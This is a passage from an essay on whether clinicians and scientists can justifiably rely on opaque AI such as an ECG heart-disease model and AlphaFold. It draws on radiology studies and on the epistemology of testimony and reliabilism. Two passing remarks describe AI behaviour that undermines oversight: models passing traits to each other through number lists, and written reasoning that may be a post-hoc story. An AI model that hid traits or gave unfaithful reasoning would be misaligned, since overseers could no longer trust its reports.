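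By comparison, the chance for a flagged patient with no visible sign is 24%. The sign would have been in the tracing, which the model had already analyzed. The scan is separate evidence, and the reviewer can use it without knowing how the model works. The 4% figure assumes that the scan is as reliable for flagged patients as for everyone else. It would be wrong if the same unusual anatomy misled both the model and the scan.

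Specialists can also know more about an unusual group of patients than a model has had the chance to learn. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* describes a test on children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a rare disease that makes bones break easily. At least five radiologists disagreed with the tool on 86 occasions, and they were right on 76. Most of the tool's errors were fractures it missed. The result is encouraging for human review, but radiologists are trained to recognize fractures, and five who agree are a better check than one reviewer.

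### How clinicians respond to unexplained results

Lebovitz and colleagues spent ten months at Urbanside and observed 40 radiologists in three departments for more than 500 hours in all. The radiologists had to form their own judgment before looking at the AI tool's result. In every department, the result usually differed from the radiologist's judgment, and the tools' results came without explanations.

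Only the lung cancer radiologists regularly used the results. When their tool marked a spot on a CT scan that they had passed over, they zoomed in, changed the contrast, scrolled through the neighboring slices and looked up older scans. One radiologist checked three unexpected marks this way, accepted two and rejected the third. Lebovitz and colleagues call this interrogating the AI, but the radiologists never learned why the tool had marked a spot and had to look there for reasons of their own. The method works when a radiologist has overlooked evidence that they would recognize on a second look. It helps much less when the tool flags a whole ECG, and if the evidence is invisible even on close inspection, a radiologist who demands to see it will again veto the finding.

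The breast cancer radiologists had less than three minutes per patient on average and had come to see most of their tool's marks as a waste of time. They usually glanced at a mark and dismissed it. The bone-age radiologists had only one X-ray to go back to, and they rarely changed their minds after looking at it again. Their textbook showed a standard hand for each year of age, but the tool gave answers such as 11 years 8 months, and one radiologist admitted that she couldn't explain such a figure if anyone asked. Lebovitz and colleagues lacked the long-term health records to tell whether ignoring the tools had harmed anybody.

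Other clinicians trust AI too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up the radiologists' confidence. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Here is how often the radiologists gave the correct rating:

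| Experience | When the suggestion was correct | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures show that even very experienced radiologists can abandon judgments they are able to make. The study used no real AI system and the researchers chose the error rate, so the figures don't measure how often automation bias harms patients.

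Dratsch's radiologists could have checked each suggestion against the image. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, users defer more as an output becomes harder to verify independently. That would make reviewers especially prone to automation bias when an AI relies on evidence they do not recognize. But the breast and bone-age radiologists at Urbanside could not verify their tools' results and mostly ignored them. Experience may explain the difference, at least for the breast radiologists. They had seen years of marks they considered useless, while Dratsch's participants had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

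The trust clinicians report may not match what they do. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot experiment with mostly nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice of any kind.

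Overriding a very accurate model can lead to more errors. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy Across Clinician Experience* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 ear specialists and trainees diagnosed 100 eardrum images. Three months later, they diagnosed the same images again with a model's answers beside them, but no confidence scores or explanations. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 90%, while the model alone scored 95%. In 499 cases, a clinician's original diagnosis had differed from the model's. Clinicians switched to the model's answer in 395 of these and were right 95.9% of the time. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right only 31.7% of the time. Even the professors were right in only 11 of their 26 rejections.

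The comparison favored the model, though. An answer counted as correct if it matched the diagnosis two ear specialists had agreed on. The model had learned from labels by two specialists, and the researchers had left out every image on which the specialists disagreed. The clinicians may also have learned something in the three months between sessions.

People may sometimes examine a machine's opinion more critically than a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that opinion came from AI rather than a person. But the AI gave more false alarms than human first readers, and final accuracy was still lower with AI reading first (80.8%) than with a person reading first (85.0%).

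### Answering for the decision

A lung radiologist at Urbanside told Lebovitz and colleagues that she could not simply trust the machine because "you're still responsible." Suppose a cardiologist accepts a model's flag, the patient is injured during a test that turns out to have been unnecessary, and a lawyer asks what in the tracing justified the test. Or suppose she rejects the flag, the patient dies of heart disease, and the lawyer asks why she ignored a model with a good record. In either case, she may be liable for a conclusion that she could neither defend nor refute from the tracing.

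Patients may push a doctor toward accepting an AI's flag. In an online experiment, *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, participants imagined getting the results of a lung scan. When the radiologist was less worried than the AI, 47.9% chose to follow the radiologist's recommendation. About 63% did so when the two agreed or when there was no AI, and 64.5% did when the radiologist was more worried. A doctor who wants to avoid complaints therefore has a reason to accept a flag regardless of whether it is correct.

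Clinicians disagree about whether they need to know why a machine reached its answer. *Building a house without foundations* (McLennan, Fiske and Celi, 2024) reports interviews with 59 intensive-care professionals from 24 countries. One doctor said that staff had to know, partly for legal reasons. Another expected everyone to be happy with a working black box until it failed or someone used it for an unintended purpose.

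A doctor could defend a decision by the procedure she followed. Blackman and Veerapen reject the claim that using unexplained AI means failing in due diligence, and they compare such AI with clinical practice guidelines. A doctor who follows a guideline has often not studied the trials behind it, but she can show that it came from a competent body, that it applied to her patient, and that she looked for reasons to depart from it. With a model, she could show that it was soundly tested on patients like hers, that the tracing was clean, and that no other finding contradicted the flag. Blackman and Veerapen defend models that advise a doctor, but they recommend against letting unexplained models act on their own.

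The comparison is weaker for unusual patients. If a guideline warns against a drug for people with kidney disease because the kidneys clear the drug, a doctor can work out whether the warning applies to a patient whose kidneys have recovered. A model's flag comes with no such reason, so the cardiologist still doesn't know whether it applies to the marathon runner. Following the procedure shows that she acted responsibly, but the flag could still be wrong.

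A procedure can also become a formality. Lumbroso (2026) observes in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that someone who understands nothing about an output can satisfy a rule that only requires approval or rejection. He proposes that people record what would have changed each important choice, in a form that someone else can test. The cardiologist might write that she ordered a scan because of the flag, but would not have if the patient had a pacemaker or a normal scan from the past six months. A colleague could check whether she had treated other patients the same way, or argue that six months was too long, but the record would not make the model's evidence any easier to judge.

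*Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that a sound procedure is not enough and that developers should design medical models so that practitioners can understand how the models reach their recommendations. Doctors could then decide whether to change their judgments and improve their practice. A cardiologist could follow EchoNext's flags correctly for years without getting better at reading ECGs.

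## Is relying on such a system like relying on a human expert?

Patients who take a doctor's word for a diagnosis accept a conclusion based on evidence they cannot assess. If they are right to do so, a cardiologist might also be right to accept a flag from a heart model when she cannot see the evidence for it.

### Believing on an expert's word

The philosopher John Hardwig gave the classic defense of taking an expert's word in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). In the central passage, quoted in *AI and the expert* (Ross, 2022), he imagines a layperson who has not done the research behind a claim, perhaps could never learn to do it, cannot judge the expert's evidence, and may not understand how that evidence supports the claim. Hardwig argues that the layperson can still have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons for the claim, and that this makes the layperson's own belief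 rational.

For example, a cardiologist might tell a patient that he has a narrowed heart valve. He knows nothing about the valve, but he knows that she trained for years, that a hospital employs her and that his neighbor recovered under her care. All of this is evidence about the cardiologist, and on Hardwig's view it can justify the patient's belief about the valve. He would have worse grounds for a belief if he relied on his own reading of the scan.

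The middle step of the argument has to change for EchoNext, because it is unclear whether a model has reasons. The cardiologist would instead need good reasons to believe that the tracing contains information about the disease and that the model's output depends on that information. She has some, since disease was unusually common among the flagged patients who later had a scan. But unlike the patient, who has no opinion about his scan, she has used her training to read the tracing and found nothing. Hardwig's argument doesn't establish how much weight she should give her own reading.

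Ross adapts Hardwig's conditions to AI whose reasoning nobody can follow. In Ross's version, people may rely on such a model for an important task only if neither humans nor transparent models have done the task on the same scale, no transparent model could do it as well, and nobody could explain the opaque model in the time available. Ross expects these conditions to rule out many systems already in use. But it can be hard to know what a transparent model could do. Ross quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who wrote in 2019 that she had not yet come across a high-stakes task that required a complete black box.

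### Does a model's output count as testimony?

Philosophers disagree about why someone's word is a good reason to believe something. David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), held that people should believe witnesses only because experience shows that their reports usually match the facts. Philosophers call this view reductionism, because it reduces testimony to ordinary evidence from experience. Thomas Reid, in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), held that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason for doubt, a view called anti-reductionism. He thought people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe one another, and he noticed that children believe adults before they know anything about who is reliable.

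Both views allow a traveler to believe a stranger who says the station is around the corner, since most adults have plenty of experience with strangers' directions. A new machine is a harder case. On Hume's view, a model's outputs, like a witness's reports, deserve belief if they have usually been right, even if nobody can explain them. The philosopher Baron similarly claims that people can appropriately trust unexplainable AI if they have a sound inductive basis. Fan replies that opacity rules out such trust, and Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defends Baron's case against Fan.

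Reid's view gives us no reason to trust a new model by default, because the default trust he defends rests on a human tendency to tell the truth. A classifier that outputs 0.83 has no such tendency and isn't making a statement to anyone. A chatbot may seem a better candidate, since it makes statements and learned to do so from human ones, but its truthfulness depends on how a company trained it, which we can't infer from human nature. Bell points out in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that most of the concepts philosophers would use to discuss machines as testifiers are human-centered.

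Even if Reid's default covered machines, it would give way to a defeater, which is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. A cardiologist who learned in medical school that an ECG cannot reveal a narrowed valve has a defeater whenever a system flags one from an ECG. To overcome it, she would need evidence that such flags are usually right, which Hume would have required from the start.

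### Choosing an expert without knowing the subject

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson could choose between experts who disagree. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), he listed five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

Goldman thought that a layperson who cannot follow a debate may still notice which expert answers objections and which one avoids them. A layperson cannot judge EchoNext this way because it outputs only a score, with no arguments. A language model can produce long arguments, but *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) warns that the model's written reasoning may be a plausible story for an answer it had already reached.

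Credentials can still support relying on an AI system, but less than they do for a human expert. A medical license is good evidence of expertise partly because other doctors have examined how the candidate reasons. The FDA cleared EchoNext after a test that compared its outputs with heart scans, so the clearance mainly certifies a track record. Ross adds that licensing bodies for humans earned their own reputation over a long history, which AI lacks, and suggests counting epochs (passes through the training data) instead of years. This seems a poor substitute, because repeated training doesn't show that a system performs well when tested.

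Interests matter too, but mostly those of the model's developers. The model itself has no salary or reputation to protect, which *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) counts as a possible advantage over human experts. Its developers have both, and they choose the training data and decide which results to publish. An overseer can allow for the developers' interests without knowing what the model detects, but this only helps her judge how far to believe the published results.

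Agreement among experts is the most tempting source to carry over. No cardiologist can confirm what EchoNext found in a tracing, but a second model might flag the same patient. Ross thinks there may be no better way to establish an opaque model's trustworthiness than to build several independent ones and see whether they agree. How much the agreement is worth depends on how independent they are. Take the model from the earlier example, which flags 75 of 100 ill patients and 180 of 900 healthy ones, and add a second model with the same accuracy:

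| Second model | Ill patients both flag | Healthy patients both flag | Share who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 75 | 180 | 29% |
| Trained on similar data | 71 | 162 | 31% |
| Fully independent | 56 | 36 | 61% |

The middle row shows what happens if the second model also flags 95% of the ill patients and 90% of the healthy patients whom the first one flagged. Its agreement adds almost no evidence that a patient is ill, because it would probably have agreed either way. Goldman made the same point about a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Even a thousand followers who agree with the guru add no evidence that he is right.

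Two ECG models trained on records from the same hospitals could easily be in that position. Both might have learned the same shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general, such as a quirk of one hospital's recording equipment. Models with different names aren't necessarily independent either. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which passed traits to each other through number lists, probably had a common origin. Ross therefore asks for models with different designs and different training data, but doubts whether enough of them exist. To find out whether two models are independent, a hospital would need their track records so that it could compare their errors on patients whose condition it knows.

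People can check an expert's track record without understanding the evidence the expert used. In Goldman's example, a layperson cannot calculate when an eclipse will happen, but can watch the sky and see whether the astronomer's prediction was right. Similarly, an ultrasound scan can show whether a flag from EchoNext was right. The track record is therefore the most important of the five sources, and the credentials and the agreement of other models depend on it. *Knowledge about skepticism* accepts that people can gain knowledge from expert testimony, but doubts that this knowledge is grounded in criteria like Goldman's for choosing experts.

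### Reasons that colleagues can criticize

Ross argues that an expert's reasoning is as much of a black box to most people as an opaque model is. That is true for a patient, but if his cardiologist misreads a scan, another cardiologist can point to the measurement she got wrong. The patient benefits from this even if he never hears about it, because a doctor who often made such mistakes would have trouble keeping her job. When EchoNext flags a patient, nobody can say whether the evidence was good, including the cardiologist, her colleagues and the model's developers.

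Certification is the main weakness in the comparison with experts. Ross attributes patients' trust in doctors to the institutions that certify them, but those institutions are staffed by experts who can assess a candidate's reasons. Ross concedes that certification will be harder to adapt to AI than the rest of the comparison.

Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, disputes the analogy between human experts and AI systems, arguing that they don't deserve the same blind trust merely because both are somewhat opaque. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy is meant to show only that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, which doesn't require showing that AI is an expert. They also suggest that a system may be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

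That is a fair defense of a modest analogy, but it does not explain what the authority rests on. The authority of most instruments rests partly on theory. Physics explains why the liquid in a thermometer rises, and therefore why the reading will be too high in direct sunlight. Nobody has such a theory for EchoNext or can question it as they would an expert. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) accordingly argues that the principles entitling scientists to rely on deep learning are philosophically new.

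In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine deny that AI systems have expertise, but hold that a person who has properly mastered one can form a hybrid with it that has expertise. This works well when the person can judge what the machine found, as a radiologist can when a tool points out a spot on a scan. But a cardiologist paired with EchoNext still couldn't tell a colleague what was wrong with the tracing.

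Marchal and colleagues want AI agents themselves to provide an audit trail of their evidence and to state the conditions under which a conclusion would no longer hold. When the evidence is something humans don't recognize as meaningful, an accurate trail would end in a feature that no reader could evaluate. The stated conditions could still help. If a system warns that its flags don't hold for patients with pacemakers, a doctor can act on that warning without knowing what a flag was based on.

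### Experts who cannot explain their skill

Some human experts cannot give reasons for their conclusions either. Philosophers often mention chick sexers, who sort day-old chicks by sex and supposedly cannot say how they do it. Hatcheries employ them anyway, because they can check the sorting once the chicks grow up. If that is reasonable, people don't always need reasons that someone can criticize to accept a conclusion.

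In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), the psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar worked with an experienced sexer to identify the shape beginners should look for when sexing chicks. After brief instructions, beginners judged photographs about as well as professionals. The professionals had been using something that other people could see and learn to name, but this may not be true of a model's evidence.

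People also have some idea of how other people make mistakes. A hatchery manager can guess that a sexer will make more mistakes at the end of a long shift, and can give a doubtful chick to someone else. Models can fail in ways that nobody would guess. In *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen (2023) describes a small printed patch that makes image classifiers identify a toaster, whatever else is in the picture. A person sees the patch as a jumble of colors and doesn't make the same mistake.

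Chick sexing therefore supports relying on a track record when cases are similar and the right answer is soon known. EchoNext is easier to check than many systems because a scan can show within days whether it was right. But patients vary far more than day-old chicks, so its track record provides little evidence about its accuracy on unusual patients.

### Who answers for an opaque system?

Scientists depend on one another much as patients depend on doctors. A physicist may use a colleague's statistical analysis without being able to check it. Koskinen defends the widely held view that such dependence requires trust and not mere reliance. Trust, unlike mere reliance, can be betrayed. A colleague who invents data betrays the physicist, whereas a rope that snaps does not betray the climber who relied on it. Only someone who can take responsibility for their actions can be trusted in this sense.

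On this view, scientists may rely on an instrument they don't understand as long as somebody else understands it and is accountable for it, just as people who cross a bridge trust its engineers. Koskinen argues that opaque AI doesn't meet this condition, because not even its developers can know all the steps that matter to its results. Scientists who depend on the system therefore have no one they can trust to have the relevant knowledge. Koskinen doesn't object to using opaque AI to come up with ideas that people then justify separately. EchoNext's approved use is close to this, since the diagnosis is still made by ultrasound.

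Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that Koskinen asks too much of people who take responsibility. Parents are commonly liable for damage their three-year-old does, though they don't fully understand how the child's brain produced the behavior. Peters thinks it is enough if developers can design, monitor and control a system so that it follows accepted procedures and works reliably. He also argues that Koskinen's standard would disqualify human scientists, whose minds are opaque even to them. Scientists deal with this through outside checks, such as replication and training in methods, and developers can check their models in similar ways.

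The example of the child does not fully support Peters's argument. A parent who pays for a broken window has taken responsibility for the damage, but this gives the neighbors no reason to believe what the child tells them. The comparison with scientists' minds is stronger, but Koskinen had already replied that in science, the justification for a claim is public and does not depend on the thought process that led to it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream, but other chemists could ignore the daydream and check whether the ring fitted what they knew about benzene. A model's conclusion may have no separate justification to examine.

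Peters took this up in a second reply, *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), using the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. The neuroradiologist points to plaques in a particular region and mentions her training on thousands of scans and the high accuracy of her earlier diagnoses. Peters argues that explanation software can do the same for an opaque model by highlighting the features the model used and reporting its training and accuracy. Developers can test whether a highlighted feature mattered, for example by masking it and checking whether the model does worse.

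Training and accuracy carry over to a model that uses unrecognized evidence, but the plaques are harder to match. They support the diagnosis because other neuroradiologists know that plaques are associated with Alzheimer's. If software highlighted a stretch of an ECG that looks normal to every cardiologist, masking that stretch could show that the model used it, but not why it should indicate disease. Peters's suggestion that trust comes in degrees is more convincing. If so, Koskinen's argument gives scientists a reason to trust work based on opaque AI less than work they can fully examine, but not a reason to withhold trust entirely.

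In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Ortmann (2025) argues that accountability depends on whether empirical tests have compellingly established a system's reliability for a given use, and on whether the researchers who ran the tests deserve trust. On this account, nobody has to understand the system itself. Ortmann's example is AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence.

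Protein science is well equipped for such tests. Since 1994, research teams in a regular competition called CASP have predicted protein structures before seeing the laboratory results. Scientists can hold the organizers responsible if the answers leak or the scoring is unfair. This repairs much of the chain that Koskinen describes, and a hospital trial could do the same. If a trial of EchoNext was careless, the people who ran it can be held responsible. But they cannot tell a cardiologist whether a flag applies to her unusual patient, as a colleague who understood the evidence might.

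AlphaFold is also an easier case than EchoNext in one respect. Biologists already believed that a protein's amino acid sequence largely determines its shape, so they recognized the sequence as evidence, but they lacked the rule for predicting the shape from it. Cardiologists, by contrast, had reason to doubt that an ECG contained any evidence of a narrowed valve.

### Does AlphaFold produce scientific knowledge?

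Laboratories had determined about 170,000 protein structures by 2020. AlphaFold had predicted more than 200 million by 2024, and scientists often use the predictions without testing them. Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, argues that this makes it impossible to hold all of these claims:

- AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
- An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows suitably from theories, laws or mechanisms that are themselves scientific knowledge.
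- Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, meaning that no human knows it or has any way to get at it.

If AlphaFold's untested predictions are knowledge, they must rest on a known principle. But no human knows a general principle of protein folding that would yield them, so the principle would have to be strongly opaque.

Zakharova still holds that AlphaFold produces knowledge, because scientists use its structures as they use structures from laboratories, and both are sometimes wrong. Zakharova also still holds that scientific knowledge requires a known principle. Astronomers know that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because they have a theory of its orbit. Even if a guru had a good record of predicting Nobel-worthy discoveries, nobody would say that science already knew whatever the guru predicted next.

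Zakharova rejects the remaining assumption, the ban on opaque knowledge, drawing on the philosopher Alexander Bird. On Bird's account, science as an institution can know something that no individual scientist does. For this to happen, the outputs must state something that could be true or false, there must be ways of filtering out errors, and other parts of science must be able to use the results. Zakharova argues that AlphaFold meets these conditions, so the principle it has learned can be part of scientific knowledge even though nobody can state it.

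This assumes that AlphaFold has picked up a principle. *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?* offers some support for that assumption. Many philosophers argue that scientific theories must be roughly true, because otherwise their success would be a miracle. The paper argues that if this reasoning is sound, similar reasoning applies to systems like AlphaFold2. Zakharova grants, however, that AlphaFold might rely on shortcuts that don't reflect how proteins fold in nature.

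It may be easier to relax the requirement of a known principle. Zakharova considers a looser version that also accepts predictions derived from enough data by methods that suitably filter out errors, but objects that meeting it would show only that AlphaFold is reliable. For many decisions, reliability may be enough. A drug company choosing which molecule to test wants to know how likely a predicted shape is to be right. Even if science knew a folding principle that no human could state, the company's chemists couldn't use it to spot a protein whose predicted shape is wrong.

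### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

An overseer who decides that a system deserves some authority must also choose what to do with her own opinion. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that people should let an authority's judgment replace their own reasons instead of weighing it alongside them. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) traces this view, known as preemption, to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Lange gives the main argument for it, which is that if an authority is reliably better than you are, mixing in your own judgment risks making you less accurate.

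Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and a doctor 70% of the time, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree on 34% of patients, with only the model right on 27% and only the doctor right on 7%. The model is therefore right in 79% of their disagreements, and the doctor would do worse by following her own opinion unless she could tell which disagreements she was right about.

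The doctor's opinion is still useful, because the model is right 95% of the time when she agrees with it and 79% of the time when she doesn't. If she replaced her own reasons with the model's answer, she would be 90% confident in every case. If she considered both, she would give the same answers, but with 95% confidence when she and the model agreed and 79% when they disagreed. If she operated only when she was at least 85% sure, the first approach would lead her to operate whenever the model's answer favored surgery, and the second only when her own opinion favored it too.

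Lange favors the total evidence view, in which people add the system's output to their own reasons. Lange argues that the usual objections to preemption, in which the output replaces those reasons, are stronger for AI. People may assume that such an accurate system has already considered everything they know. They may also find it harder to notice when it is misleading them, since it doesn't hesitate or contradict itself as a confused expert might. And a doctor who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained output gets no new reasons in return.

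But adding is hard when nobody knows what the system's evidence is. In the earlier screening example, among flagged patients, 58% were ill when the doctor also saw a sign of disease and 24% were ill when she did not. She could learn those figures only from patients whose condition was already known. If she tried to work them out from the tracing, she would risk counting the same sign twice.

Lange's actual rule asks for less weighing than the name of the view suggests. A user should defer to a system that has earned authority, except in these situations:

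- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange thinks few current systems have earned such authority, though some narrow medical imaging tools come close. If a system has earned it, the rule does not permit a cardiologist to reject a flag just because she cannot see the evidence. Her disagreement also does not count as that of a comparable authority if the model is much more accurate than she is. She can cite a recent normal heart scan, because the model never received it. A marathon runner's tall wave is a doubtful reason to reject the flag, because the model may already have accounted for it.

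## Does a reliable record justify a belief nobody can explain?

Lange's rule applies to systems that have earned authority, and a system that uses unrecognized evidence can earn authority only through its record. Suppose EchoNext flags a patient. The cardiologist sees nothing wrong in his tracing, but she knows how often such flags have been right, so she comes to believe he may well have heart disease. Philosophers disagree about whether a good record is enough to justify a belief like hers.

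### Reliability or reasons

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Alvin Goldman set it out in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). He observed that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization often lead to false beliefs, and that people regard beliefs formed in these ways as unjustified. Perception, memory and good reasoning usually lead to true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) notes that Goldman left the required share of true beliefs vague, though it must be well above half. The believer doesn't have to know that the process is reliable. A small child who sees a dog is justified in believing there is a dog, even if she has never wondered whether her eyes can mislead her.

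The rival view, internalism, is that a justified believer must have a reason she could find by reflecting on her experiences and other beliefs. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, treats evidentialism as reliabilism's main competitor. Evidentialists hold that a belief is justified if the believer's total evidence supports it, and most of them are internalists.

Access views and reliabilism disagree when a believer has good reasons but a bad source. Suppose two hospitals buy heart models, each with a validation report showing excellent results. One report is genuine, but the other is a skillful forgery, and its model does no better than chance. The doctors at both hospitals read their reports carefully and believe the models' flags. On an access view, both groups are equally justified because they have the same reasons. On the simplest form of reliabilism, the doctors with the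 useless model are not justified at all. Some reliabilists soften this verdict by calling such people blameless, like a driver who speeds because of a faulty speedometer.

### Norman, Truetemp and the chicken sexer

The best-known objections to reliabilism describe someone whose source is reliable but who has no reasons for the belief. In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined a man called Norman, whose clairvoyance is always right. Norman has no evidence for or against the existence of such powers and has never checked whether he has one. One morning he has a hunch that the US president is in New York, and he believes it.

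BonJour concluded that Norman's belief about the president is unjustified, although a perfectly reliable process produced it. If Norman believes that he is clairvoyant, he has no reason to, so that belief cannot support his belief about the president. If he doesn't believe that he is clairvoyant, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the president is, and he ought to dismiss the thought as a hunch.

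Keith Lehrer's example from 1990 replaces clairvoyance with technology. *Theory of Knowledge*, as quoted in *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue*, describes a surgeon who secretly implants a device in a patient called Mr. Truetemp. A sensor on his scalp measures the temperature, and the device makes him think of the correct figure. He thinks that it is 104 degrees and, though slightly puzzled, accepts the thought without checking a thermometer. It is in fact 104 degrees, but Lehrer denies that Truetemp knows this.

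Goldman replied that Norman does have a reason for doubt. If he had such a power, he would have noticed by now that he kept forming strange beliefs that turned out to be true. He has noticed nothing of the kind, so he has evidence that he isn't clairvoyant, which defeats his belief. Beddor tests the reply with Baby Norman, who is too young to have expected any such evidence. Baby Norman sees his mother, hears the dog and clairvoyantly senses his father in the kitchen. Beddor is inclined to regard all three beliefs as justified, but admits that others may not share this intuition.

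Others question the examples themselves. In *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, Zalabardo argues that BonJour relies on a doubtful idea of what responsible believers must do. *Reliabilism, truetemp and new perceptual faculties* argues that Lehrer left out so much about Truetemp's situation that readers fill in the details wrongly.

The case of the chicken sexer seems to support reliabilism, since most people would agree that he knows which chicks are male even though he can't say how. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar case from the philosopher Richard Feldman, in which an expert bird-watcher and a novice who is guessing both correctly identify a pink-spotted flycatcher. The expert can't describe the mental process behind the identification, and might say only that recognizing birds is what an expert does.

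But that answer is a reason, and an internalist can accept it. The bird-watcher remembers years of identifying birds correctly, and a working chicken sexer has had trainers and employers check thousands of chicks. Someone who woke up with the same skill and no history of checks would be much more like Norman. The chicken sexer has a reason to trust himself, so he is a poor example of someone whose belief is justified without accessible reasons.

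| Believer | Is the source reliable? | Evidence that it is reliable | Reason the believer can state from the case itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman | Yes | None | None |
| Truetemp | Yes | None | None |
| Experienced chicken sexer | Yes | Past checks | None |
| Overseer with sound validation results | Yes | Past checks | None |

### A reason about the source

The overseer resembles someone who lives with Truetemp more than Truetemp himself. Suppose he keeps announcing the temperature, and his wife checks his announcements against a thermometer for a year and finds that they always match. When the thermometer breaks, she can reasonably believe him, even though neither of them knows about the device in his head. Her belief satisfies reliabilists because it comes from a reliable process, and it also satisfies internalists because she can state a good reason for it.

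A cardiologist with sound validation results can satisfy both views in the same way. Goldman said Norman lacked a history of odd beliefs that other reliable methods had confirmed, and the comparison of EchoNext's flags with ultrasound scans provides one. But the cardiologist's reason for trusting a flag is about the model and would be the same for every patient it flags, while a colleague who pointed to a missing wave would have a reason about this patient's heart.

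The record also supports a weaker belief than it may appear to. In the earlier screening example, 75 of the 255 flagged patients were ill. A doctor who believed each flagged patient was ill would be wrong 71% of the time, so no reliabilist would call those beliefs justified. She can justifiably believe that a flagged patient has about a 29% chance of being ill, and perhaps that he should have a scan.

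The checks must also come from outside the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Roxanne, a driver invented by Jonathan Vogel. Roxanne believes that her tank is full because the fuel gauge reads "full", and concludes that the gauge was right. After doing this many times, she decides that the gauge is reliable, but her method could never have revealed a faulty one. A hospital would make the same mistake if it checked a model against diagnoses that doctors had based on the model's flags.

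### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, adapted reliabilism to computer simulations, whose steps are too many for anyone to check. On their view, which they call computational reliabilism, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process. They name four sources of reliability:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements.
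- Robustness analysis, which tests whether substantially different models give the same result.
- A history of successes and failures with the methods used.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider a weak source by itself.

They illustrate robustness with two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other modeled movement between populations.

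Durán and Formanek ask for more than Goldman, who did not require believers to show that their methods were reliable. In their view, researchers don't have to follow the computation, but they must be able to give reasons for trusting any verification procedure they rely on. Those reasons may need reasons of their own, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends.

EchoNext is harder to verify than a simulation. Someone who simulates the weather starts with equations from physics and can check whether the program solves them. Engineers can check that EchoNext's software runs as designed, but they can't compare it with a theory of how valve disease changes a tracing, because they don't have one.

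Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning. On this account, a person is justified in believing an output if a reliable system produced it. Durán sorts the indicators of reliability into three types. The first, technical performance, includes accuracy, error rates and the handling of data. The second, scientific practice, concerns whether experts have built accepted concepts, theories and models into the system. The third, the social construction of reliability, includes replication, debate among scientists and checks on whether an output fits established beliefs. No indicator is decisive, and the weight of each depends on the context.

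Two of the three types require some fit with accepted knowledge, which is difficult for a system that uses unrecognized evidence. Durán's main example shows why someone might want this requirement. In 2016, the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 ID photographs to sort faces into criminal and non-criminal. It reached an AUROC of 0.954. Durán describes this as classifying about 95% of faces correctly, but an AUROC does not measure that. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had apparently found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still calls the original network unreliable because it had no connection with what is known about crime, which depends on laws and social conditions as well as on people.

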